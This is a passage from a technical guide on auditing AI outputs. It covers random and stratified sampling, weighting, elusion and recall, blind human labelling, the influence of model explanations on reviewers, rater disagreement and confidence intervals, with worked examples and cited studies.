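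Sample splitting achieves the same thing without collecting more labels. The developers could use 50 labels per variant to choose the winner and the other 50 to score it. The score would again average 70%, but its typical error would rise from 4.6 to 6.5 points. If the variants truly differ, the developers would also be less likely to pick the best one, because they would be choosing with fewer labels.

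Selection-aware inference tries to use the labels more efficiently by accounting for the selection step in the calculation. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, SIREN, for developers who have searched for a good prompt. SIREN starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of questions not used in the search. It splits the pool in two, uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to score the weighted mixture, and averages the results over repeated splits. Its confidence interval allows for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

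The paper compares ways of reporting a tuned prompt's score. The comparison covers 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, using two prompt-search methods. The table gives the average difference from a reference score, in percentage points.

| Reporting method | Lowest average difference | Highest average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the whole pool | +1.0 | +3.1 |
| Choose on one part, score on the other | −0.4 | +1.7 |
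| The same, averaged over ten splits | +0.1 | +2.3 |
| SIREN | −0.2 | +0.1 |

These differences are only partly error, because the reference follows SIREN's rule for weighting prompts. At the setting used, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. Someone who plans to use only the best prompt may reasonably expect to beat that average. The differences of 1.0 to 3.1 points therefore probably overstate the winner's curse, and they don't show that SIREN is the best method for every purpose.

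Fresh data must also match the claim that developers want to make. Ning and colleagues studied agents that turn research ideas into programs, test the programs, and pursue the ideas that score best. For each of 18 classification tasks, the researchers used one part of the data to choose an idea and its highest-scoring program, and another part to compare that program with 12 new implementations of the same idea.

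The chosen program beat the new implementations by an average of 0.38 accuracy points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) with one type of agent and 0.45 points (0.05 to 1.12) with another. The comparison used separate data, so the advantage was more than luck on the original test items, but it came from the specific program rather than the idea behind it. A few tasks accounted for most of the advantage, and the median difference across tasks was only about 0.03 points.

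### When splitting the data does not help

Sample splitting removes the winner's curse when the scores are right on average and the only problem is that the same noise affected both selection and scoring. It can't correct a judge that makes the same kind of mistake on both halves. If a judge passes 10% of wrong outputs, it will on average pass 10% of them on fresh data too. Auditors need human labels to measure that error rate or correct for it.

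Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how serious this can be when a model evaluates untried decisions. One example is a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. Past records show how each refugee fared in only one city, so researchers train a model to predict how they would have fared elsewhere. The researchers then choose the assignments with the best predictions, and often estimate the benefit from the same predictions.

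To avoid reusing the same errors, some researchers train one model to choose the assignments and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. But the two models can share a bias. If both are too simple to capture the true relationship, they will make similar errors. Designers also commonly pull predictions towards a default value where data are scarce, to reduce the effect of noise. If a city is bad for a certain group but few of its members have gone there, both models may predict results that are too good, and the evaluation will then overstate how well the group would do there.

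Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee matching in a world where no assignment could do better than a random one. Using the standard method, they still estimated employment gains of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% range in published studies of real refugee data. They also surveyed 55 *Management Science* papers on data-driven decisions and found that all but two used model-based evaluation.

Splitting the data is enough in simpler cases, such as a trial that gives everyone in a group the same treatment and compares a few group averages, because each average is an unbiased estimate. For decisions tailored to individuals, Bastani and colleagues recommend inverse probability weighting on held-out data if past decisions were random with known probabilities. This method relies on actual outcomes from cases where the past decision matched the proposed one, which are few when there are many possible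 decisions.

The simulation shows only that the method could have produced the published gains even if there were no real ones, not that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the refugee-matching teams produced new estimates without using a model to fill in the missing outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues accept that these establish real gains.

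## Draw the audit sample

Fresh human labels can correct a misleading precision figure only if auditors choose the items by chance. Drawing and labelling such a sample takes six steps:

1. Fix the population and the period, for example every candidate that the system produced in September.
2. List every candidate, including those the system did not promote.
3. Freeze the list by saving a dated copy with each item's confidence and promotion status.
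4. Choose the sample size, draw the items with a random number generator, and record its seed, the starting number that lets someone else repeat the draw.
5. Label every item drawn.
6. Report how many items the reviewers could not label, and keep them in the total.

### How each step can fail

When a system produces near-duplicates, it is easy to leave the population vague. *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery* (Levine, 2015) gives an example from electronic discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit search their files for documents the other side has requested. In a collection of 500,000 documents, 100,000 (20%) are responsive, meaning they match the request. Removing duplicates takes out 50,000 responsive documents and 350,000 others, which raises the responsive share to 50%. Both figures are correct, but for different populations. A bug-finding tool that reports one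 fault fifty times creates the same ambiguity, so auditors should decide before the draw whether they are counting reports or distinct faults.

The list is incomplete if the system discards some outputs without logging them. Suppose the invented system deleted 2,000 of its 6,000 low-confidence candidates, and only 400 of the deleted ones were right. The log would then hold 8,000 candidates, 5,000 of them right. A random sample from the log would give an estimated precision of about 62.5%, when the true precision of the pool is 54%, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

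Systems with several stages can lose items at each one. Law firms, for example, often filter documents by keyword, then use software to pick out those likely to be responsive, then have people read those. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) therefore want auditors to sample the documents excluded at every stage. If each of the three stages keeps 70% of the responsive documents that reach it, the whole process finds 34% of them. An audit that sampled only from documents that passed the keyword filter would put the figure at 49%.

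The list can change during the audit unless it is frozen. Developers may fix or delete wrong items before the auditors draw them. The system may also rescore its candidates, so the group sizes no longer match the groups the auditors sampled.

The sample is not random if the auditor takes convenient documents, such as the earliest ones, or draws again after an unwelcome result. An auditor who draws two random samples of 200 from the invented system's pool and reports the higher figure will overstate the system's precision by about 2 percentage points on average. Levine advises anyone who takes several samples to be ready to show all of them. He also warns against planning to decide from 400 documents, looking at the results, and then adding 600 more before deciding.

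Reviewers can bias a random sample by replacing hard items with easier ones. Suppose 108 of the 200 items drawn are right, but 20 of the 200 are hard to judge and only 4 of those are right. The other 180 include 104 right items, or 58%. If the reviewers replace the hard items with ones like the rest, they will report about 58% instead of 54%. If they can't judge the 20, they should report 104 right, 76 wrong and 20 unknown. The share right in the sample is then between 52% and 62%, depending on how many of the unknown items are right.

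*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of bounds to a whole population, which shows how much an audit depends on the random draw. If reviewers find 108 right items and 92 wrong ones in a pool of 10,000, those labels alone prove only that the pool's precision is between 1.1% and 99.1%. If the 200 items were drawn at random, auditors can give a much narrower range, because a random sample is very unlikely to differ that much from its pool.

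### Simple random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every item in the pool has the same chance of selection, and the share of sampled items that are right estimates the pool's precision. The standard error of this estimate, its typical distance from the true precision over repeated samples, is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the pool's precision and n is the number of labels. With 200 labels from the invented system's pool, that is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points.

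Auditors can often do better by dividing the pool into strata and drawing a separate random sample from each. The invented system's three confidence groups can serve as strata. Every item must belong to exactly one stratum, and auditors must know how many items each contains. For stratum h, let N_h be the number of items in it, W_h its share of the pool, n_h the number of labels it gets, and p_h the share of those labels that are right. Then:

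estimated pool precision = Σ W_h p_h

variance = Σ W_h² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × S_h² / n_h

Here S_h² measures how mixed the stratum is. It is very nearly the true share of items that are right times the share that are wrong, so it is largest when half the items are right. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The factor in brackets reduces the standard error when auditors label a large part of a stratum. It makes little difference here, so the calculations below leave it out.

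Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the pool. With 200 labels, the top group gets 20, the middle group 60 and the low group 120. The variance is:

0.1² × 0.09 / 20 + 0.3² × 0.21 / 60 + 0.6² × 0.24 / 120 = 0.00108

The standard error is therefore 3.3 points, lower than a simple random sample would give. A simple random sample might include 15 top items or 25, which would move the estimate down or up, whereas a stratified sample always includes 20. In this pool, differences between the strata account for 13% of the total variance, and proportional allocation removes that part.

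### Where to spend the labels

Proportional allocation doesn't account for how mixed each stratum is. If nearly every item in a stratum is right, a few labels are enough to show it, and the rest would be more useful in other strata. Neyman allocation minimizes the variance for a given number of labels by setting n_h in proportion to W_h × S_h.

For the invented system, W_h × S_h is 0.030 in the top group, 0.137 in the middle group and 0.294 in the low group, so 200 labels divide into 13, 60 and 127. This split barely improves on proportional allocation. The last column of the table gives the size of the simple random sample that would estimate pool precision equally well.

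| Allocation of 200 labels | Top / middle / low | Error for the pool | Error for promoted items | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 20 / 60 / 120 | 3.5 points | about 6.7 points | 200 |
| Proportional | 20 / 60 / 120 | 3.3 points | 6.7 points | 230 |
| Neyman | 13 / 60 / 127 | 3.3 points | 8.3 points | 233 |
| Equal | 67 / 67 / 66 | 4.0 points | 3.7 points | 155 |
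| Half on promoted items | 100 / 33 / 67 | 4.3 points | 3.0 points | 133 |

Equal allocation does worse than not stratifying. The low group holds 60% of the pool and has a fairly even mix of correct and incorrect outputs, so it contributes most of the uncertainty, yet it gets only a third of the labels.

Neyman allocation helps more when some strata are much more mixed than others. Suppose 90% of a pool is in a stratum that is 99% right, and the other 10% is in one that is 50% right. Proportional allocation gives the mixed stratum 20 of 200 labels, and the standard error is 1.3 points. Neyman allocation gives it 72 and reduces the standard error to 1.0 point. But S_h depends on the share of the stratum that is right, which auditors don't know before the audit. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) use proportional allocation in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified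 Importance Sampling* because estimating each stratum's variance would itself take many labels.

The best allocation also depends on which precision figure the auditors want. Proportional allocation puts only 20 labels on promoted items, so the standard error of audited promoted precision is 6.7 points. Putting 100 labels on promoted items and dividing the rest 33 to 67 reduces that to 3.0 points, but the error for the pool rises from 3.3 to 4.3. Auditors who need both figures could start with the proportional sample and draw 80 more promoted items, for 280 labels in all. The errors would then be 3.0 points for the promoted items and 3.2 for the pool. They should plan the extra draw in advance rather than add it in response to a disappointing first result.

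### Weight the results

A stratified sample usually looks different from the pool, so auditors can't treat it as one big sample and take the overall share right. Suppose they use the 100/33/67 allocation and find 90 right items in the top group, 23 in the middle group and 27 in the low group. That makes 140 right out of 200, or 70%. The correct calculation weights each group by its share of the pool:

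0.1 × 90/100 + 0.3 × 23/33 + 0.6 × 27/67 = 54.1%

The unweighted figure is about 16 points too high because half the labels come from a group that makes up a tenth of the pool. Under equal allocation, the unweighted figure would be about 67%.

Inverse probability weighting makes the same correction whenever items have different inclusion probabilities, whether or not there are strata. If π_i is item i's inclusion probability, z_i is 1 if the item is right and 0 if it is wrong, and N is the size of the pool, then:

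estimated pool precision = (1 / N) × Σ z_i / π_i

The sum runs over the sampled items. In the example, each top item had a 10% chance of selection, so it counts as 10 items. Each middle item counts as about 91 and each low item as about 90. The 140 right items in the sample represent about 5,410 right items in the pool, which again gives 54.1%.

An auditor can give candidates unequal chances of selection without intending to. Suppose a system stores 10,000 candidates in 1,000 batches of 5 and 100 batches of 50, so each batch size accounts for half of the candidates. Candidates in small batches are right 70% of the time and those in large batches 38%, for an average of 54%. If the auditor picks 200 batches at random and then one candidate from each, about 91% of the sample will come from small batches, and about 67% of the sampled candidates will be right. Each candidate in a small batch had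 ten times the chance of selection of one in a large batch, so weighting each sampled candidate by the size of its batch brings the estimate back to 54% on average.

### Confidence does not have to be calibrated

Stratifying by a system's own confidence doesn't require trusting that confidence. As Choi and colleagues explain, the scores only sort items into groups, and the estimate depends on the random draw within each group and the group's known size. Suppose the invented system reported 99% confidence for its top group, 98% for the middle and 97% for the low group. It would be badly overconfident, but the groups would contain the same items and the audit would give the same estimate.

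Stratification reduces the error only if the groups differ in how often they are right. If the scores carried no information, all three groups would be about 54% right. A proportional sample would then have almost the same error as a simple random one, but equal allocation would still be wasteful.

Choi and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. They asked models to answer 8,000 of the questions and to state their confidence in each answer as a number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% correctly. The researchers then pretended not to know which answers were right, divided them into strata by confidence, and drew audit samples of various sizes, repeating each kind of audit 5,000 times. With 200 labels, the typical errors were:

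| Allocation | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4.56 points |
| Proportional | 2.46 points |
| Neyman, using the true variances | 2.41 points |

A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so proportional stratification helped somewhat. Equal allocation was about as accurate as a simple random sample of 75, because most answers fell into a few confidence bands and many of the labels went to the sparse ones. The researchers weighted the results correctly, so none of the allocations produced a noticeable bias.

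The Neyman figure is a best case that real auditors may not reach, because it uses variances calculated from the full set of answers. Proportional allocation came within 0.05 points of it without using those variances. The simulation assumes that every label is correct, which is reasonable for multiple-choice questions but not for human judgements of bug reports or long answers.

Several models were strongly overconfident on both MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 points. Audits of GPT-5.5's answers on that test followed the same overall pattern, although the estimates varied more when there were few labels.

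### Sample what the system held back

Auditors sometimes skip the unpromoted items because they expect most of them to be wrong. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron that shows the danger. Lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident on 51 topics, and kept searching until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. The precision of their searches was 79%, so checking the documents they had retrieved would not have revealed how many they had missed.

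In legal work, an elusion test checks the excluded documents to measure elusion, the share of them that are responsive. Levine notes that elusion is easier to sample than recall because auditors already know which documents the system excluded. To measure recall directly, they must first find a sample of responsive documents. If 10% of a collection is responsive, reviewers must read about 4,000 documents to find 400.

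For the invented system, the excluded set is the middle and low groups together, and elusion is 50%. Auditors who have already drawn the proportional sample don't need a separate test, because its 180 labels on those groups estimate elusion with a standard error of 3.6 points. Recall then follows from elusion and audited promoted precision:

recall = promoted right / (promoted right + excluded right) = 900 / (900 + 0.5 × 9,000) = 16.7%

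The confidence interval for recall needs its own calculation, because both parts are uncertain.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when right items are rare. In Grossman and Cormack's example, 1% of the documents in a collection are responsive, so a review that excluded every document would have an elusion rate of only 1% despite finding nothing. The rate becomes useful once auditors multiply it by the number of excluded documents, which gives the number of responsive documents the system missed. Suppose a system promotes 12,000 of 1,000,000 documents, and 80% of those, or 9,600, are responsive. If elusion is 1%, the excluded set contains another 9,880, so the system has missed more than half of the responsive documents.

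Grossman and Cormack propose a stratified sample of 2,400 documents to check a whole review:

| Documents sampled | Number |
|---|---|
| Identified for production to the other side | 400 |
| Rejected by human reviewers | 400 |
| Excluded by the software | 1,600 |

If the firm also filtered by keyword beforehand, the audit also includes 1,600 documents from those the keywords excluded. The documents the software excluded get the most labels because responsive ones should be very rare among them. Even a sample of 1,600 may contain none, which sets only a rough upper limit on how many the software missed. An independent reviewer labels all the samples, shuffled together, without knowing which group each document came from.

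They also recommend searching the excluded documents for important kinds of documents that the review may have missed altogether. A targeted search can find rare documents that a random sample would probably miss. But its results can't be used to estimate elusion, because the searchers chose documents that were likely to be responsive.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, makes a similar case for economists who use language models to label data. He studied 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not remote. When the model flagged a posting as remote, the posting's text confirmed it about 95% of the time. But the model failed to flag 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote, which a check of only the flagged postings would not have revealed.

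The missed postings were also about twice as long as the ones the model caught and tended to be for better-paid jobs, so missing them lowered the estimate of how much more remote jobs pay. The estimate was 0.086 on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 0.14 after correction. Farahat then removed each kind of error, using the employers' markings as the truth. Removing the wrongly flagged postings changed the estimate only from 0.086 to 0.077, but adding the missed ones raised it to 0.153, close to the 0.150 obtained from the employers' markings.

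The employers' markings are imperfect, since 86% of the postings that the model seemed to flag wrongly were remote according to their own text. Farahat doesn't claim that misses always matter more, because wrongly flagged items usually do more damage when the labelled category is rare and the errors are random. Auditors have to read some unflagged items to find out whether those conditions hold.

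His data also show why the unflagged items need strata. Farahat divided the postings into ten equal groups by how likely the model was to flag a job with that industry, experience level and type of work. In the lowest group, 44 of 3,536 unflagged postings were remote, so reading 100 of them would turn up about one miss. In the highest group, 743 of 2,852 were remote, so reading 100 would turn up about 26. The largest unflagged strata contributed most of the uncertainty in the audit, because one posting read there could represent 300. A mistaken label in such a stratum would move the estimated share of remote jobs by about 0.8 percentage points.

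### Drawing likely errors more often

When errors are rare, most items in a random sample turn out to be right. Importance sampling draws likely errors more often and then weights each item to correct for the uneven selection.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are wrong, and a warning score flags 1,000 items that include 90 of the errors. A simple random sample of 200 estimates the 1% error rate with a standard error of 0.7 points. Labelling 100 flagged items and 100 others instead reduces the standard error to 0.4 points. A simple random sample would need almost 600 labels to match that.

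The risk comes from errors the score missed. Only 10 of the 9,000 other items are wrong, so about nine samples in ten will contain none of them, and the estimate will usually be near 0.9%. If a sample does contain one, it counts as 90 items and the estimate jumps to about 1.8%. The estimates are therefore right on average, but usually slightly too low and occasionally far too high.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine importance sampling with strata. They keep the proportional allocation between strata, but within each one they oversample items scored as likely errors. On six datasets, they compared the method's average squared error with that of simple random sampling. A relative efficiency of 2 means the method does as well as a simple random sample twice as large.

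| Dataset and number of labels | Importance sampling alone | Combined with strata |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits, 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default, 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest gain they describe was on MNIST, a set of digit images that the classifier got wrong about 1% of the time. With 100 labels, the combined method had a relative efficiency of 8.97. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling because the score led to sampling the wrong items. Adding strata fixed this but made the result worse on the handwritten digits. The researchers could compare settings because they had every label, but an auditor has to choose the score and how strongly to rely on it before seeing the results.

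Adaptive sampling uses early labels to decide how to allocate later ones. Choi and colleagues use it to approximate Neyman allocation. They label a pilot sample of 10 items from each stratum, estimate how mixed the labels are in each stratum, and use those estimates to allocate the remaining labels.

Averaging the pilot and later labels together would bias the result. Suppose 90% of a stratum is right. If all 10 pilot items happen to be right, the stratum looks uniform and gets few further labels, so the lucky pilot counts heavily in its average. If the pilot happens to include several wrong items, the stratum gets many more labels, which dilute the unlucky result. The average over repeated audits is therefore too high. Choi and colleagues avoid this by letting the pilot items represent only themselves and using the second sample to estimate the rest of the stratum:

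stratum estimate = (pilot items right + items not in the pilot × share right in the second sample) / items in the stratum

This estimate is unbiased, but it makes little use of the pilot. In the invented system, the pilot would use 30 of the 200 labels. Even if the pilot revealed exactly how mixed each stratum was, the remaining 170 labels would leave a standard error of 3.5 points, which is worse than the 3.3 from proportional allocation. In the pool where 90% of the items are in a stratum that is 99% right, a pilot of 20 labels could reduce the error from 1.3 points to about 1.0, although 10 labels per stratum are too few to guarantee that.

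## Collect human labels the system has not influenced

A random draw prevents the system from influencing which items people label, but not how they label them. Reviewers who can see the system's verdict, its confidence score or a persuasive explanation may accept items they would otherwise have rejected.

These mistakes do most damage when precision is low. Let t be the share of right items that reviewers pass, f the share of wrong items they pass, and p the true precision. Then:

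reported precision = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If reviewers pass 98% of correct items and 30% of wrong ones, the formula gives a measured precision of 0.98 × 0.54 + 0.30 × 0.46, or 67%, for the invented system's pool. The true precision is 54%.

| True precision | Reported precision |
|---|---|
| 99% | 97% |
| 90% (promoted items) | 91% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 54% (whole pool) | 67% |
| 20% | 44% |

Only 10% of the promoted items are wrong, so reviewers have few chances to pass a wrong one, and the right items they reject offset most of the wrong ones they pass. In the pool, 46% of the items are wrong, and reviewers' errors make the measured share 13 points too low, a drop of more than a quarter. The measured gap between the promoted items and the pool is therefore 24 points instead of 36. As with biased selection, labelling more items would not reduce the error for the pool. Auditors who know t and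 f can correct the measured share, but they usually know neither.

### Reviewers follow the verdicts they see

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much people's labels change when they can see a language model's suggestions. They hired 410 people online, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, people read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Groups who could see GPT-4's suggested themes chose 81% to 87% of them, compared with 40% for groups working unaided.

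The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its text suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

A similar pattern appeared at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations. Assessors rated on a three-level scale how well cited documents supported a system's answers. According to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), their labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch and 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels.

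Neither result proves that the labels got worse, since a model's output may help people notice something they had missed. But the labels are no longer independent of the model, so they can't be used as a reference for measuring it.

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) describes both an unblinded and a blind check of the same kind of label. Alam used a simple rule to classify language models' answers to questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. The rule labels an answer unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. Alam first reviewed 100 answers with the rule's verdicts displayed, agreed with 95 of the verdicts, and found no fair answer labelled unfair or unfair answer labelled fair. Alam later improved the rule and labelled 120 answers without seeing its verdicts. These labels matched the rule's 86.7% of the time, and the rule had labelled 12% of the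 fair answers unfair.

The comparison is only suggestive because the two sheets contained different answers, one person did all the labelling, and an earlier blind sheet of 30 answers also showed no confusion between fair and unfair.

Blind labelling can take longer. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports that two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 texts, then labelled without seeing the model's output. Agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the study went back to showing the labels. For an audit, showing the labels to save time would usually be a mistake. In the time reviewers need for 200 unblinded labels, they could produce 133 blind ones, which would raise the standard error for the invented pool from 3.5 points to 4.3. That increase is much smaller than the 13-point error that blinding would avoid.

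### Explanations can help or mislead

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
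|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% |

Half the answers were right, but an audit by the people who saw a one-sided argument would have reported a precision of 66%. Most of the increase over the answer-only group came from accepting more right answers, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 4 points. Each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance. The apparent benefit of seeing both sides is also uncertain.

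Other experiments also give mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. When the AI was wrong, participants recovered from its mistake 27.5% of the time if they saw only its prediction and 47.5% if they also saw its explanation. The explanation helped, but participants still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

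In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation, although the effect tapered off as the explanations became more persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no significant difference in overreliance between people who saw explanations and people who didn't. An auditor can't tell in advance which result will apply to a new task, so hiding the explanation is safer wherever reviewers can do without it.

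### A blind labelling protocol

1. Write the criteria before anyone sees the audit sample, and try them out on other items.
2. Mix promoted and unpromoted items in one list, in random order, with new identifiers.
3. Remove the system's verdicts, confidence scores and any sign of which items it promoted.
4. Have two people label every item without consulting each other.
5. Give disagreements to a third person, who also can't see the system's verdicts.
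6. Allow "undecidable" as an answer, and report how many items received it.

Mixing the items matters because reviewers' standards drift. If they label all the promoted items first and become stricter later, the promoted items will look better than they are. Identifiers can also reveal where an item came from, for example if the system numbers its candidates by rank.

Search researchers have long disagreed about the best order for showing documents to assessors. TREC traditionally sorted documents by identifier so that assessors couldn't tell how highly any system had ranked them. NTCIR, a similar evaluation series run from Japan, puts the most promising documents first, in the hope that assessors will work faster and agree more.

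Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, compared labelling documents in random order with labelling them in prioritised order. They collected eight labels for each of 32,375 pairs of a search topic and a document, four in each order. They found no substantial difference in the time per document, and the difference in agreement was probably too small to matter in practice. But prioritised order tended to make assessors favour documents that many systems had ranked highly, which would favour promoted items in a precision audit.

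Prioritised order did produce labels that were slightly more reliable for evaluating new systems. That advantage matters for a shared test collection, but much less for an audit of one system.

Earlier items can affect how people judge later ones, and a random order spreads such effects across promoted and unpromoted items alike but doesn't remove them. Sakai and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Eisenberg and Barry in which people rated 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale. People avoided extreme scores at first, apparently saving them for later, so they rated the best documents too low when those came first.

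A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose both have the error rates in the earlier example and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 21% of the pool, and if a third person resolves every disagreement correctly, the audit's estimate will be 58%. The remaining error of 4 points comes from wrong items that both readers pass, which the third person never sees. If both readers have read the same misleading explanation, they will probably pass more of the same wrong items, and the third person will catch fewer of them. Auditors can look for shared mistakes by also giving the third person a random sample of the items on which the readers agreed.

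### When reviewers need the explanation

A reviewer can't check a mathematical proof without reading its argument, and may need a bug report to know where to look. Auditors can still hide the confidence score, the verdict of any automatic checker and whether the system promoted the item. For a bug report, they can first provide only the program, the location and the alleged fault, and ask the reviewer to try to trigger the fault. For a proof, they can ask the reviewer to mark the first step that doesn't follow, which is harder to do from a general impression that the proof looks convincing.

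Another option is to show the explanation only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when labelling text with a language model's help. An expert then reviewed a set of items focused on disagreements between the annotators and the model. In some of these disagreements, the annotators had missed a label.

In an audit of promoted items, having an expert recheck only the labels that disagree with the system would bias measured precision upward. Promoting an item amounts to judging it right, so the expert would see only the items the reviewer rejected. With the earlier error rates, the expert would restore the 2% of right items that the reviewer rejected but never see the 30% of wrong items that the reviewer passed. Reported precision would rise from 91% to 93%, further from the true 90%.

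Auditors should keep a reviewer's first judgement even if the reviewer later changes it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants made a choice and then saw an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and differed from their choice, participants given text explanations switched to it 73.3% of the time if they had no AI experience and 36.9% of the time if they did. A reviewer may also have a good reason to switch, such as a test that makes the program crash. Recording that reason, and reporting precision both before and after the explanation, shows how much the measured precision depends on the explanation.

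Auditors can also plant items they know are wrong, with explanations as confident as the rest, and count how many the reviewers pass. This estimates f directly if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the system's own. It is especially useful if developers trained the system on reviewers' approval, because that training may have made its explanations more convincing without making its answers more accurate.

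### Undecidable items

Counting undecidable items as right or wrong can create a false result. Alam was testing whether switching off parts of a language model made it less biased, and some of the altered models produced garbled answers. Counting those as "not unfair" would have made a damaged model look fairer, so Alam excluded unclassifiable answers from the calculation and reported their number separately.

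Leaving out unclassifiable answers is not enough when there are many. One altered model's rate of unfair answers seemed to fall from 71% to 58%, but 25 of its 80 answers were unclassifiable. The rate over all 80 could be anywhere from 40% to 71%, depending on how those 25 are counted. Alam discarded this run and every other run in which more than 20% of the answers were unclassifiable.

### When experts disagree

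A more basic objection is that experts often disagree, so an audit may have no correct label to use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Dear Algo*, 2026) faced this problem when they audited a feature of Meta's social network Threads that lets users ask for more or less of a subject in their feed. A language model classifies each post as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to the request, and a strict filter admits only those classified as relevant.

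Six raters working blind produced 900 ratings of 300 pairs of a request and a post. They were unanimous on 118 pairs. Any two raters gave the same label 67.7% of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.25. On this measure of agreement, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. A seventh rater, also working blind, settled 178 of the disagreements, and the researchers excluded the other four pairs for lack of evidence.

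Of the 89 usable pairs that the filter had admitted, 84 had a final label of relevant, five partly relevant and none irrelevant. Precision is therefore 94.4% if only relevant pairs count as correct, and 100% if partly relevant ones count too. The strict figure depends somewhat on the seventh rater, who decided the 13 pairs that had no majority label and called nine of them relevant. If that rater had called all 13 partly relevant, strict precision would have been 84%. The researchers also tried two other ways of combining the ratings, which gave strict figures of 88% and 86%.

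Even with weak agreement, the audit shows that the filter rarely admits irrelevant posts and that roughly 84% to 94% of what it admits is fully relevant, before allowing for the small sample. However, Wang and colleagues chose their main measure and threshold only after inspecting the labels, so they call the result descriptive. Auditors who write down both a strict and a lenient reading before they see the labels avoid any suspicion that they chose the more flattering one.

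Disagreement between assessors matters less when the aim is to compare systems. Sakai and colleagues cite a study by Ellen Voorhees in which assessors labeled the same documents somewhat differently, but the ranking of search systems changed little. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, which often leaves their ranking unchanged but makes each precision figure hard to interpret without knowing the assessor's criteria.

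Reviewers who see the same suggestion may follow it, so high agreement does not prove accuracy either. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes when working unaided, but 38% when the themes were already highlighted on the screen. An agreement rate is therefore informative only if the auditors also disclose what the reviewers could see.

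## Put an interval around a small audit

Even a careful audit's estimate depends on which items happen to be sampled. Suppose auditors label 20 of the invented system's 1,000 promoted items and find 18 right. Their 90% estimate happens to match the true figure, but another 20 items could easily have given 80% or 100%. A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate might be.

If auditors drew many samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true precision. As Webber (2012) explains in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, this doesn't mean that the true value has a 95% chance of lying in one particular interval. The true value is fixed, and the interval either contains it or doesn't. The 95% also accounts only for chance in which items are sampled, not for reviewer errors such as passing wrong items, which shift the whole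 interval.

### Why the textbook formula fails

Most introductory courses teach this interval, where p is the share of the sample that is right and n is the number of labels:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 18 correct out of 20, the 95% normal-approximation (Wald) interval runs from 76.9% to 103.1%, but precision can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 labels can't establish the precision exactly.

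The formula calculates the standard error from the sample, so a sample with unusually few errors gets an unusually narrow interval. The interval is also symmetric, although a precision near 100% has much more room to be lower than higher. If the true precision is 90%, about 12% of samples of 20 contain no errors, and their intervals all miss the true value. Across all samples of 20, the interval contains the true value 87.6% of the time instead of 95%.

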